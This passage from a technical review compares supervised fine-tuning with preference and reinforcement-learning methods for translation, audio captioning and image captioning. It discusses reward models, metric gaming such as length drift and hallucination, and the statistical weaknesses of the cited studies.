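$$-\log \sigma\big(d\,[\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l|x)]\big)$$

where $d$ is the difference between the translators' scores. If they gave two translations 5.8 and 5.6, the model has little reason to separate them. If they gave 5.8 and 2.0, the pressure is strong. When Zhu and colleagues discarded the distances and kept only the ranking, the score fell to 82.22, barely above SFT. In translation, where two outputs may differ by one word, knowing which is better may not be enough.

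### Corrections of an older system

Professional translators often correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. The original output and the corrected version, called a post-edit, form a preference pair without extra annotation, because the editor meant the post-edit to be better. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained on such pairs and got the best results by running SFT on the post-edits first.

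That works only if the post-edits are good enough to imitate. Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026), in *StalePO*, describe the opposite case at Amazon, where editors had corrected the output of older systems. A newer model already translates better than most of these corrections, but they still contain useful information about matters such as house style. For a pair of this kind, the researchers use the loss

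$$\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much more likely the post-edit and the older output have become since training began. The loss favours making both less likely, and the older output most of all. A second penalty applies if the model's own original translation becomes less likely, and a third limits changes at each token. The model can thus learn from the direction of the correction without copying the corrected text.

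Dhaipule and colleagues tested this on a 120-billion-parameter model translating from English into Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each translation for seven kinds of error, and the table shows the change in the share of translations that passed all seven checks.

| Training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| SFT on post-edits | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| StalePO without the token-level limit | +7.4 |
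| StalePO | +14.9 |

Professional translators confirmed a gain of 13.8 points for StalePO, mostly in style and fluency, though accuracy dropped by 3.5 points. On Turkish, where the researchers had not filtered the post-edits for style, the gain was only 4.6 points. Preference pairs can therefore be useful even when the preferred translation is worse than the model's own, but standard DPO failed to exploit them.

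### Specialised domains and cases where SFT is enough

Some of the advantage that papers credit to preferences may come from reinforcement learning itself. In *Reasoning Before Translation*, An, Jungo and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on Swiss legal texts in two ways, SFT and GRPO, using the same references for both. GRPO rewarded outputs for a high chrF score against the reference and for reasoning in the required format before translating.

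| Model | COMET before training | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.05 | 76.47 | 79.47 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 77.99 | 77.25 | 81.52 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 82.49 | 82.45 | 83.08 |

Each model improved by learning from its own scored attempts, without preference labels. The best model gained the least. It is unclear whether a lawyer would notice the improvement, because a legal expert's ratings of 240 translations correlated only weakly with COMET (0.24) and hardly at all with chrF (0.05).

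Larger systems combine the methods. *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) describes running SFT on Gemma 3 and then reinforcement learning against several quality models. One of these, MetricX, rated the final 27-billion-parameter model above the original on all 55 language pairs tested. Professional translators checked ten pairs and found improvement in seven, no gain in the two that translated into German, and a decline from Japanese to English because of mistranslated names. MetricX's estimate of errors for English to German had nevertheless fallen by 27%. The report doesn't separate the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning.

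*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports the gains from SFT and reinforcement learning separately. SFT raised the score for translating paragraphs into English from 0.527 to 0.549, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.555. When a model is still weak in a language, training on ordinary references may produce most of the improvement.

Preference training can even fall behind supervised fine-tuning when good pairs are scarce. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation* (2025), a study of Lebanese Arabic, CPO scored below a form of supervised instruction tuning. The rejected translations came from the language model itself, with no systematic check of what made them worse.

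## Audio captioning without reference captions

Translation researchers can train on millions of reference sentences, but audio captioning has far fewer references because someone must listen to every clip and describe it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *BRACE* that the two most common public datasets, AudioCaps and Clotho, have only about 45,000 clips between them. Hegde and colleagues at Qualcomm tried to improve a captioning model with preference labels instead. They report that people preferred the new captions to the starting model's, though the evidence for this is mixed. They also report that the method performed about as well as SFT on references, but the evidence for that is very thin.

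### Building a reward model on CLAP

A reward model for audio captions has to compare text with sound. Hegde and colleagues built theirs on CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), which has one network for audio and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the content. Training gives matching clips and captions similar embeddings, and mismatched ones different embeddings.

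The simplest reward would be the similarity of the two embeddings, known as CLAPScore, which needs no reference. But CLAPScore follows human judgment only loosely. In *Human-CLAP*, Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.28 between CLAPScore and listeners' ratings of how well 2,405 descriptions matched their sounds. Fine-tuning CLAP on about 1,900 rated examples raised this to 0.46. Guo and colleagues tested LAION-CLAP, the release that Hegde and colleagues used. It scored 83 out of 100 at spotting captions with one wrong noun, but only 61 on AudioCaps and 56 on Clotho at picking which of two human-written captions annotators preferred. The embeddings evidently contain useful information about a caption's accuracy, but their similarity measures it only crudely.

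Hegde and colleagues therefore trained a small network on top of the embeddings. CLAP supplies 512 numbers for the clip and 512 for the caption. The network takes all 1,024, passes them through layers of 512 and 128 units, and outputs a score $r$ between 0 and 1. It scores the two captions in a preference pair separately, and training reduces this loss, where $r_w$ is the preferred caption's score and $r_l$ the other's:

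$$L = -\log \sigma\big(5\,[r_w - r_l]\big) + 0.1\,\big(r_w^2 + r_l^2\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss with the score difference multiplied by five. Without the multiplication, a caption scoring 1 would have only a 73% predicted chance of beating even a caption scoring 0, compared with 99% with it. The second term discourages high scores for either caption. The researchers added it to reduce overfitting, and it also sets the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry model does not determine.

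The public preference pairs came from *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a study in which four people judged each of 3,421 pairs. Hegde and colleagues kept only the unanimous judgments, which left 3,028 pairs, and used 80% of them for training. They also paired each clip with a random caption from elsewhere so that the reward model would learn to penalise captions unrelated to the sound. For Qualcomm's own recordings, annotators judged another 4,424 pairs of captions generated by the captioning model.

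The public pairs include some reference captions. A person wrote at least one of the captions in roughly 750 pairs from each dataset, so the reward model could learn something about human captions from these pairs. Keeping only unanimous judgments may also have been a mistake, since Gooding and Mansoor's reward models for summaries benefited from some disputed pairs.

### Training the captioner

The captioning model was small, with about 15 million parameters, so that it could run on devices with little memory. For each clip it wrote two captions. One was the greedy caption $w^g$, made by taking the most likely word at every step, and the other was a random sample $w^s$. The reward model scored both, and each update followed this gradient, a self-critical method borrowed from image captioning:

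$$\nabla_\theta L \approx -\big(r(w^s) - r(w^g)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w^s)$$

If the greedy caption scores 0.6, the update makes a sampled caption that scores 0.7 more likely and one that scores 0.5 less likely. The greedy caption is what the model would produce in use, so a sample gets a positive reward only if it scores higher than the model's current output. The loss uses no reference caption, and it has no KL penalty to keep the captioner close to the starting model.

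In early runs, the model learned to raise its reward by writing overlong captions, much as OpenAI's summarisers had drifted towards their length limit. Hegde and colleagues responded by subtracting a penalty from the reward of any caption longer than an expected length $L_e$, which they set at 13. For a caption of length $L_c$, their penalty simplifies to

$$\alpha\, \frac{(L_c - L_e)^2}{L_c}$$

On AudioCaps they used $\alpha = 0.4$. A caption of length 14 loses only 0.03 points, but one of length 20 loses 0.98, which is close to the reward model's maximum score. On the proprietary recordings they used $\alpha = 1.0$, so a caption of length 20 would lose 2.45 points.

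### What listeners preferred

For ordinary and difficult clips, annotators compared captions generated before and after this training. The win rates below are for the captions from after training and exclude ties.

| Clips | Human win rate | Reward model's win rate | CIDEr before | CIDEr after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, ordinary | 47.97% | 51.80% | 0.321 | 0.318 |
| AudioCaps, difficult | 53.93% | 59.14% | 0.336 | 0.347 |
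| Proprietary, ordinary | 53.41% | 64.51% | 0.797 | 0.632 |
| Proprietary, difficult | 59.11% | 69.88% | 0.457 | 0.446 |

Only the last human win rate is clearly above 50%. For the proprietary recordings, seven annotators each judged 30 different clips of each kind. That makes 210 judgments per kind, which gives a 95% margin of error of about seven points either way. For AudioCaps, four annotators evaluated 250 pairs, which gives a margin of about six points if each pair counts once. The other three win rates are therefore compatible with no preference.

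The way the researchers chose the difficult clips also biases the comparison. On AudioCaps, they took the 250 clips with the lowest scores on FENSE, an automatic caption metric. On the proprietary recordings, they took clips for which annotators had rejected both of the model's captions. A caption that has already failed is easy to beat, so almost any change to the model might win on these clips, and the ordinary clips have the opposite bias. A second caption sampled from the unchanged model would have been a useful control. Weighting the two AudioCaps groups by size (707 ordinary clips and 250 difficult ones) gives an overall win rate of 49.5%, so training did not improve captions overall on that dataset.

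Hegde and colleagues attribute the weak result on ordinary AudioCaps clips to a shortage of preference data. With 1,178 training pairs, the new captions won 43.55% of comparisons on these clips, and with 2,422 pairs they won 47.97%. The increase fits this explanation but is small enough to be due to chance. Another possible reason is that the captioner was trained on Qualcomm's recordings, while the public reward data came from a different source.

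The reward model overestimated the new captions' win rate by 4 to 11 points in all four groups. Some overestimation is expected, because training had optimised the captions for that reward model. The researchers argue that the reward model matched human preferences better than the other metrics they tried on AudioCaps. Its win rates differed from the human ones by 4.19 points on average, only slightly less than the 4.35 points for Sentence-BERT, an existing model that compares a caption's meaning with the references.

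### Why CIDEr fell

On ordinary proprietary clips, CIDEr fell by about a fifth, from 0.797 to 0.632, while people preferred the new captions 53.41% of the time. That preference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that people noticed a loss of quality. CIDEr probably fell because the starting model had learned the typical phrasing of Qualcomm's captions during SFT, and the new reward did not favor that phrasing.

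Zhou and colleagues give an example of how word overlap can mislead. The reference is "Paper crackling with female speaking lightly in the background", and three captions receive these CIDEr scores:

| Caption | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Young woman speaking with crinkling noise | 0.11 |
| Wind blowing lightly followed by a female speaking | 0.41 |
| The same caption about wind, with "and in the" added at the end | 0.64 |

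The first caption is correct but paraphrases the reference. The second mentions wind that isn't in the audio, but it scores higher because it shares "female speaking" and "lightly" with the reference. Adding three meaningless words raises the score again.

To see how common such failures are, Zhou and colleagues compared metrics with human choices between captions. They first asked people to rate single captions from 1 to 4, but agreement between raters was only 0.18 on Clotho and 0.23 on AudioCaps, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Asking people to choose between two captions raised agreement to 0.48 and 0.33. This table shows how often each metric's ranking matched people's choices when models had written both captions. Guessing would give about 50%.

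| Metric | AudioCaps | Clotho |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (four-word version) | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 52.1% | 50.7% |
| CIDEr | 61.2% | 56.0% |
| Sentence-BERT | 73.6% | 66.9% |
| FENSE | 84.6% | 72.8% |

CIDEr did much better when one caption described a different clip, matching human judgments at least 91% of the time. Vedantam and colleagues found the same pattern in their test with images.

Zhou and colleagues created FENSE by combining Sentence-BERT with a program that detects broken sentences. If the program puts the probability of an error at 90% or higher, FENSE divides the caption's score by ten. Zhou and colleagues chose the error types after looking at outputs from the same captioning systems used in the test, so the 84.6% may overstate FENSE's performance. FENSE also needs reference captions, and it compares the generated caption with them without using the audio.

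The metrics had already affected which systems looked good. One system in the study used reinforcement learning and had a design that came second in a competition scored by CIDEr and a related metric, but people ranked it last of four systems on Clotho. Their top choice was a program that found the most similar training clip and copied its human-written caption.

Language models now do some of this evaluation. *MMAC*, a 2026 benchmark, compares eight captioning systems using four language-model judges and human annotators. It reports almost the same ranking from all five, with an agreement of 0.981, where 1 means identical rankings. But comparing training methods requires choosing between two versions of the same system, which is harder than ranking eight different ones.

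### The claim to match supervised training

Hegde and colleagues had two annotators compare 100 pairs of captions. Each pair had one caption from the RLHF model and one from a model given further SFT. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that SFT with references improved the results and that RLHF remained competitive. In the revised version, they still call the two methods comparable but do not give the result of the annotators' comparison.

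A sample of this size could not have settled the matter. The 95% margin on a win rate near 50% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10 points either way. If RLHF won exactly half of 100 judgments, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. Reducing the margin to five points would take nearly 400 judgments. Ties make the problem worse, because the researchers leave them out of their win rates. Having both annotators judge every pair would help a little, but two opinions on one pair are less informative than opinions on two different pairs.

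The paper also shows two examples. In the bee clip, the RLHF caption is clearly more accurate than the SFT one. In the other clip, a piano is playing while something taps or ticks. The starting model wrote "A musical genre is playing", which RLHF changed to "A musical instrument is playing", and the SFT model wrote "Music plays". The RLHF caption makes more sense than the original, but none of the three captions mentions the piano.

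Before any preference training, the captioner was trained with SFT on 80,000 of Qualcomm's captioned clips, so even a large and careful comparison would not show that captioning can work without references. Only the additional fine-tuning avoided them. This is useful for a company that wants to improve a working captioner without more reference captions, but it doesn't help a developer who has no captioned clips.

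In the proprietary comparison, the SFT targets were the winning captions from the preference pairs, so both methods used the same human judgments. RLHF also learned from the rejected captions, through the reward model, and from fresh samples. A tie would mean that the rejected captions and fresh samples made little difference, but it would not show how RLHF compares with SFT on carefully written captions.

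Better captions might have changed the result. In *SonicCaps*, Lahrichi, Ferras and colleagues (2026) used a language model that accepts sound to write about 15 million captions for 700,000 clips. They gave the model each clip with an existing caption or description, and told it to include background sounds and avoid speculation. In human evaluation, the new captions scored significantly higher than those in existing datasets, mainly because they were more descriptive and precise. Lahrichi and colleagues used the captions to train models for finding sounds, so it is still unknown whether SFT on them would beat preference training. With around 24 captions for each clip, the dataset would at least give a captioner several valid ways to describe the same sound.

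### Rewards from CLAP and language models

Hegde and colleagues needed human labels because CLAP similarity is a weak proxy for human preference. In *Optimizing CLAP Reward with LLM Feedback*, Ahn, Byun and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the similarity score without collecting such labels. They subtracted 0.1 points for every repeated word and combined the result with Llama 3's ratings of qualities such as grammar, naturalness and detail. They compared training on this reward with SFT alone and with reinforcement learning on CIDEr. Thirty people rated the captions from 1 to 5 for naturalness and for how well they matched the sound.

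| Dataset | Training | CIDEr | Naturalness | Match to the sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotho | SFT | 0.399 | 2.73 | 3.69 |
| Clotho | SFT, then CIDEr reward | 0.437 | 3.89 | 3.52 |
| Clotho | SFT, then combined reward | 0.272 | 4.22 | 4.12 |
| AudioCaps | SFT | 0.604 | 4.37 | 3.64 |
| AudioCaps | SFT, then CIDEr reward | 0.729 | 3.05 | 3.34 |
| AudioCaps | SFT, then combined reward | 0.411 | 4.53 | 3.82 |

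On both datasets, the combined reward gave the lowest CIDEr and the highest human ratings. Reinforcement learning on CIDEr gave the highest CIDEr, but people rated its captions as matching the sounds slightly less well than those from SFT. On Clotho, where references often contain "in the background", the CIDEr-trained model produced the caption "A musical instrument is playing a musical instrument in the background". On AudioCaps, an automatic check found fluency errors in 41% of its captions, compared with 2% after SFT.

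The two models trained with reinforcement learning differed mainly in their reward, so comparing them mostly isolates the reward's effect. The comparison used only 20 clips, though, and on AudioCaps the combined-reward model's advantage over SFT is within the margin of error for both ratings. The combined reward also uses reference captions, since half of its CLAP component compares the sampled caption's similarity to the sound with the reference caption's.

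Ahn and colleagues also tried CLAP similarity as the only reward on AudioCaps. CIDEr dropped to 0.017, and 83% of captions had fluency errors. Adding the repetition penalty brought CIDEr back up to 0.400 and cut the error rate to 8%, and adding the Llama 3 marks as well cut it to 3%. CLAP seems to reward a caption for containing the right words, whether or not they form a sentence. Hegde and colleagues' reward model also uses CLAP embeddings, but it was trained on human judgments of fluency as well as accuracy, which may be why its main weakness was length rather than fluency.

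CIDEr does not always fall when people prefer the new captions. In *Advancing Audio-Based Text Generation with Imbalanced Preference Optimization*, Zhou, Liu and Cao (2025) used two larger captioning models, Pengi and Qwen-Audio, to caption the same clips. Two listeners made 400 choices between the models' captions. The researchers then gave each caption's label to the other likely captions that the same model had produced for that clip, which made the training data five times larger. When listeners preferred too few of a model's captions to give it enough good examples, the researchers also trained it on the other model's preferred captions.

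People preferred the captions generated after training to the earlier ones in 62.5% of 200 comparisons for Pengi and 58.5% of 200 for Qwen-Audio. CIDEr also rose, from 0.416 to 0.448 for Pengi and from 0.441 to 0.473 for Qwen-Audio. After training, both models mentioned more of the sounds in a clip, such as drilling behind a conversation, and a reference caption may well include these. The listeners again favoured longer captions, so the training objective had to correct for length.

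Some newer systems still use reference captions but no longer reward a new caption for repeating their wording. *Closing the Verification Loop* (2026) describes a reward based on multiple-choice questions. A language model writes questions about the facts in the reference. During training, it tries to answer them from the new caption alone, and the reward is the share it gets right. If the reference mentions a piano, one question might be "Which instrument is playing?" Any caption that mentions the piano would earn the point, while "Music plays" would not. *Music Flamingo* (2025) uses a similar idea for music. A language model converts reference captions into structured descriptions, and the reward function checks new captions against them.

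These rewards avoid CIDEr's problem with paraphrase and need no preference labels, but they can only check a caption for what is in the reference. They don't reward a caption for correctly reporting a sound that the reference omits, and they may not penalize it for inventing a sound.

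## Image captioning and the scores used to train it

Image captioning has far more reference captions than audio captioning. The most widely used dataset, COCO, has at least five human-written captions for each of more than 100,000 images. With that many references, researchers could train captioners to optimize a reference-based metric years before RLHF became common. Later work trained captioners on human ratings, preferences and corrections, so researchers have tried imitation, metrics and human judgment on much the same task.

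### Training on CIDEr

The best-known method for training on a metric comes from Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. They began with SFT on the references. They then trained with CIDEr as the reward, using the update that Hegde and colleagues later applied to audio captions. It compares a randomly sampled caption $w^s$ with the model's greedy caption $w^g$:

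$$A = \text{CIDEr}(w^s) - \text{CIDEr}(w^g)$$

If $A$ is positive, every word of the sampled caption becomes more likely, and if it is negative, every word becomes less likely.

Self-critical training uses the same references as SFT, so any difference in results comes from the loss and from learning on the model's own captions. Rennie and colleagues also tried other metrics as the reward. METEOR, another metric, matches a caption's words to those of the references. All scores in this table are multiplied by 100.

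| Training | CIDEr | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 90.9 | 28.6 | 52.3 | 24.1 |
| Then CIDEr reward | 106.3 | 31.9 | 54.3 | 25.5 |
| Then BLEU reward | 94.4 | 33.2 | 53.9 | 24.6 |
| Then ROUGE-L reward | 97.7 | 31.6 | 55.4 | 24.5 |
| Then METEOR reward | 80.5 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 25.9 |

Each metric is highest for the model trained on it. Training on CIDEr also raised the other three, while training on METEOR lowered them. On COCO's official test server, a combination of four CIDEr-trained models raised the best CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7.

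### What people thought of the captions

Rennie and colleagues report no human evaluation beyond their own impression that the captions from the CIDEr-trained models were more accurate. For a photo of a blue boat beside a building, their SFT models generated "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", while the CIDEr-trained models generated "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building".

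*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) gives better evidence. It trained one captioner on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE, and another on SPIDEr, which combines CIDEr with SPICE. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relationships in two captions instead of their word sequences. Three people rated each model's captions for 492 images.

The raters judged 38% of the SFT model's captions to be at least "okay". Both metric-trained models did significantly better. The SPIDEr model beat the mixture model by 4 percentage points, even though the mixture model scored higher on every standard metric. Both were far below human-written captions, 87% of which were rated at least "okay" in a separate sample.

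Training on a reference-based metric can therefore produce captions that people like better than those from imitating the same references. But the captions then contain faults that the metric misses. Training on SPICE alone, in which grammar counts for little, produced a caption for a photo of a fire truck that included "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus". Training on CIDEr causes milder problems of this kind. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018) describes CIDEr-trained captions with bad endings, and removes these endings by limiting which words can follow one another. *CIDEr-R* (2021) gives the example "a black and white cat sitting in a mirror looking in a mirror". A model trained on a revised metric that penalises repeated words wrote "a cat sitting in front of a mirror".

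### Higher scores and more invented objects

A fluent caption can still mention things that aren't in the picture, which researchers call hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured it with a metric called CHAIR. It looks for 80 kinds of object in each caption and checks them against both the image's object labels and its reference captions. They compared five captioners after SFT and after self-critical training on CIDEr:

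| Captioner | CIDEr after SFT | CIDEr after self-critical training | Captions with an invented object after SFT | Captions with an invented object after self-critical training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4% | 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8% | 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4% | 13.6% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3% | 10.4% |

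CIDEr rose for all five models, while hallucination rose for the three most accurate, which can focus on different parts of an image as they generate a caption. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) also reports that self-critical training raises captioning metrics but makes models hallucinate more.

One of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples suggests how this happens. For a photo of a woman on the phone, the caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" has a CIDEr score of 0.54. Another model's caption, which has her sitting on a bench that isn't there, scores 0.87. If a captioner wrote the first caption greedily and sampled the second, $A$ would be 0.33, and the update would make every word in the second caption more likely, including "bench". A captioner that often guesses likely objects will match the references more often, and CIDEr may not penalise the wrong guesses enough to discourage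 guessing.

### Training on human ratings

Companies that test captioning models with human raters accumulate thousands of rated captions. *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (Seo, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) used such ratings as training data. Its dataset had about 130,000 machine-written captions, and ten people had said whether each one was good. The raters judged single captions instead of choosing between two, but their ratings, like such choices, record human judgments of a model's mistakes.

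The starting model had been trained on 3.3 million web images and their descriptions. The researchers first tried something close to RLHF, training a model to predict ratings and then using its predictions as the reward. When they weighted this reward heavily, the captioner produced the same caption for every image, such as an empty string or a single full stop. The rating model, which had not been trained on captions like these, scored them above 0.9 out of 1.

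Their other method used only captions that people had actually rated. For a caption $c$ of image $I$ with rating $r$, the update follows

$$\frac{p_\theta(c|I)}{q(c|I)}\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c|I)$$

where $b$ is the average rating and $q$ is the probability of drawing that caption from the rated set. If the average is 0.6, a caption rated 0.9 becomes more likely and one rated 0.2 becomes less likely. The fraction gives more weight to captions that the model would be likely to write itself, so a bad caption that it favours gets a strong correction.

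The researchers compared both methods with SFT on the better-rated captions. New raters judged captions for 1,000 images, and three professionals compared each caption with the starting model's. The last three columns use a scale from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better).

| Further training | "Good" ratings | Informativeness | Correctness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | – | – | – |
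| SFT, adding captions rated at least 0.5 | 66.7% | 1.78 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SFT, adding captions rated at least 0.7 | 65.8% | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted ratings | 66.0% | −0.33 | −0.35 | 0.08 |
| Reinforcement learning on actual ratings | 68.4% | 7.45 | 5.90 | 1.69 |

Only the last method clearly helped, and the improvement was modest. A model would score 7.45 if about 15% of its captions were slightly more informative and the rest were equal. Seo and colleagues explain that SFT failed because earlier models trained on the same data had generated the extra captions, so the captioner already assigned them high probability, and that the new information came from the low-rated captions.

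But the comparison was uneven. The well-rated captions made up only about 2% of the SFT data, while rated captions made up half of every batch in the reinforcement learning run that used actual ratings. This probably helps explain why more than half of the SFT models' captions were identical to the starting model's. The experiment shows that the ratings were useful, but not how much SFT could have gained from heavier use of the same captions or from new ones written by people.

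### Preferences about hallucination

Newer captioners are usually vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, applied RLHF to one called LLaVA. They paid $3,000 for 10,000 preference labels. Crowd workers chose the response with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only if neither response had any.

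In early runs, the reward model sometimes failed to detect invented details. It had started as a copy of the SFT model, so it probably made similar errors in interpreting images. Sun and colleagues therefore gave it five human-written COCO captions along with each COCO image. They also penalised longer responses because these contained more hallucinations.

LLaVA-RLHF was tested on 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-4 compared each response with a human-written answer and gave it a score from 0 to 6 that covered both accuracy and informativeness.

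| Model | Average score | Responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 7 billion parameters | 1.76 | 67% |
| SFT, then RLHF, 7 billion | 2.05 | 68% |
| SFT, 13 billion parameters | 2.43 | 55% |
| SFT, then RLHF, 13 billion | 2.53 | 57% |

LLaVA-RLHF hallucinated no less often than the SFT models it started from, although the paper presents it as less prone to hallucination. The rates differed by one or two questions. The average scores rose, presumably because the responses became more informative. On a separate test of general helpfulness, the smaller model's score rose from 86.3 to 94.1.

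Sun and colleagues also used their reward model to filter out between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's original SFT data, then ran SFT on the rest. This raised the helpfulness score only from 81.0 to between 81.2 and 81.8, while RLHF on a model trained with the original data reached 85.4. They suggest that filtering helped so little because SFT still gave the model no examples of its own hallucinations to avoid.

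### Corrections in place of choices

A choice between two long descriptions doesn't show which words were wrong. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to rewrite only the mistaken parts of each response. They collected about 1,400 corrected responses, which averaged 64 words and between two and three corrections each. Each original and its corrected version form a preference pair and are nearly identical except for the mistakes.

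They trained on these pairs with a version of DPO that emphasises the corrected words. Where ordinary DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, theirs uses

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}} \log p(y_i) + \gamma \sum_{\text{corrected}} \log p(y_i)\Big]$$

Here $p(y_i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $N$ is the total weight, so that longer responses don't automatically score differently. They set $\gamma$ to 5. If 10 of a response's 64 tokens are corrections, they carry 48% of the weight instead of 16%.

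On an automatic test with COCO images, the share of responses that mentioned an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%. LLaVA-RLHF, with about seven times as many labels, scored 38.1%, although it was built on a different model. People also checked responses to 146 prompts for errors of every kind:

| Training | Responses with any hallucination | Responses with an object hallucination |
|---|---|---|
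| Starting model | 74.7% | 33.6% |
| SFT on short human answers to questions about images | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| The same SFT and ordinary DPO on corrections | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| The same SFT and weighted DPO on corrections | 55.5% | 21.9% |
| Weighted DPO model with SFT on 1,200 GPT-4V descriptions | 75.3% | 45.2% |

Half of the overall improvement came from SFT on human answers, before any training on corrections, but it was the corrections that reduced object hallucinations. Weighting the corrected words made little difference, about two percentage points, or three responses.

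Yu and colleagues did not run SFT on the corrected responses, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from good targets and how much from comparing them with mistakes. Their SFT result with descriptions from GPT-4V, a stronger OpenAI model, is a poor substitute for that baseline because the descriptions included details that the smaller model couldn't reliably see. After this training, the smaller model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects and made many more mistakes. The human corrections stayed close to the model's own wording and level of detail, so SFT on them might well have worked better. In translation, Berger and colleagues got their best results by running SFT on corrected outputs before preference training.

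People's rewrites can also be useful without further training of the captioner. *Improving Image Captioning by Mimicking Human Reformulation Feedback at Inference-time* (2025) describes training a separate model to predict how people would rewrite a caption, then using its rewrites at inference time.

### Why a detailed caption scores badly

COCO references are usually a single short sentence, while current models can write a paragraph. This creates a problem for CIDEr-D, the version of CIDEr that *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) adopts for COCO's test server. Its length penalty multiplies the overlap with each reference by

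$$e^{-(l_c-l_r)^2/72}$$

where $l_c$ and $l_r$ are the lengths of the caption and the reference in words. A caption six words longer than the reference keeps 61% of its score, and one 20 words longer keeps 0.4%.

Yu and colleagues' model described one photo in 37 words, mentioning a small black dog on the wooden floor of a living room, watching a television that seemed to be mounted on the wall and showed another dog. Suppose all of this is correct and the only reference is the ten-word caption "A black dog sits on the floor watching a television". The length factor alone divides the description's score by about 25,000. Another model's caption, "A black cat sits on the floor watching a television", would score far higher despite getting the animal wrong, because it has no length penalty and shares nine of its ten words with the reference.

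*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with people's ratings of 500 detailed captions. CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.05, compared with 0.34 for BLEU and 0.25 for ROUGE.

### Separate rewards for accuracy and richness

A reward for accuracy alone has a different weakness, which is that it can favor less detailed captions. A caption that makes four statements about an image, all correct, scores 100%. A caption that makes 20 statements and gets 18 right scores 90%, though most people who wanted a detailed description would prefer it.

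Ye and colleagues trained one reward model for accuracy and another for richness. A language model split each caption into small statements, and several vision-language models checked whether each statement was true of the image. In pairs for the accuracy model, the preferred caption had the higher share of correct statements. In pairs for the richness model, it simply had more statements. The researchers then added the two rewards together and ran PPO on two sizes of LLaVA. These are the scores on their test of detailed captioning:

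| Reward | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Accuracy only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Richness only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Accuracy and richness | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Used alone, the accuracy reward barely helped, and the richness reward made results much worse, presumably because the model could earn it by inventing details. Combining them worked much better than using either one. The test may favour this method because, like the reward, it splits captions into statements and has a model check them. But the share of the smaller model's captions with an invented object, measured with CHAIR, also fell from 47.8% to 5.1%. Models supplied all the preference labels, and the study has no SFT baseline trained on the preferred captions.

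*CapRL* (2025) takes a more practical view of what a caption is for. A vision-language model writes questions about an image, with answers. A language model that can't see the image then tries to answer them from the caption, and the reward is the share it gets right:

$$r(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{answer}(c, q_m) = a_m\big]$$

Here $q_m$ is a question, $a_m$ is its stored answer, and each match counts as one. If the questions about the dog photo ask what animal is present, what it is watching and what the floor is made of, the 37-word description matches all three stored answers, while the caption about a cat matches only the one about the television.

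*CapRL* takes its questions from the image, whereas the similar reward in *Closing the Verification Loop* takes its audio questions from a reference caption. A caption in *CapRL* can therefore earn credit for details that no annotator wrote down. However, the reward depends on the question-writing model interpreting the image correctly, and an invented object lowers it only if it leads to a wrong answer. *CapRL* also describes using the trained captioner to write a dataset, CapRL-5M, whose captions could serve as references for other models.

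### Where references still help

References can make a reward model harder to exploit. When Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA with ordinary RLHF, it scored 1.8 on the 96 difficult questions, the same as after SFT. Its score rose to 2.1 when the reward model was also given human-written captions and explanations. The captions helped by providing evidence about the image, and LLaVA didn't have to copy their wording.

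They also indicate which details matter. Counting statements gives the same credit for the colour of a wall as for the person standing in front of it. In their test, Ye and colleagues therefore compare each caption with a detailed reference and calculate recall as

$$\text{recall} = \frac{M + E}{R + E}$$

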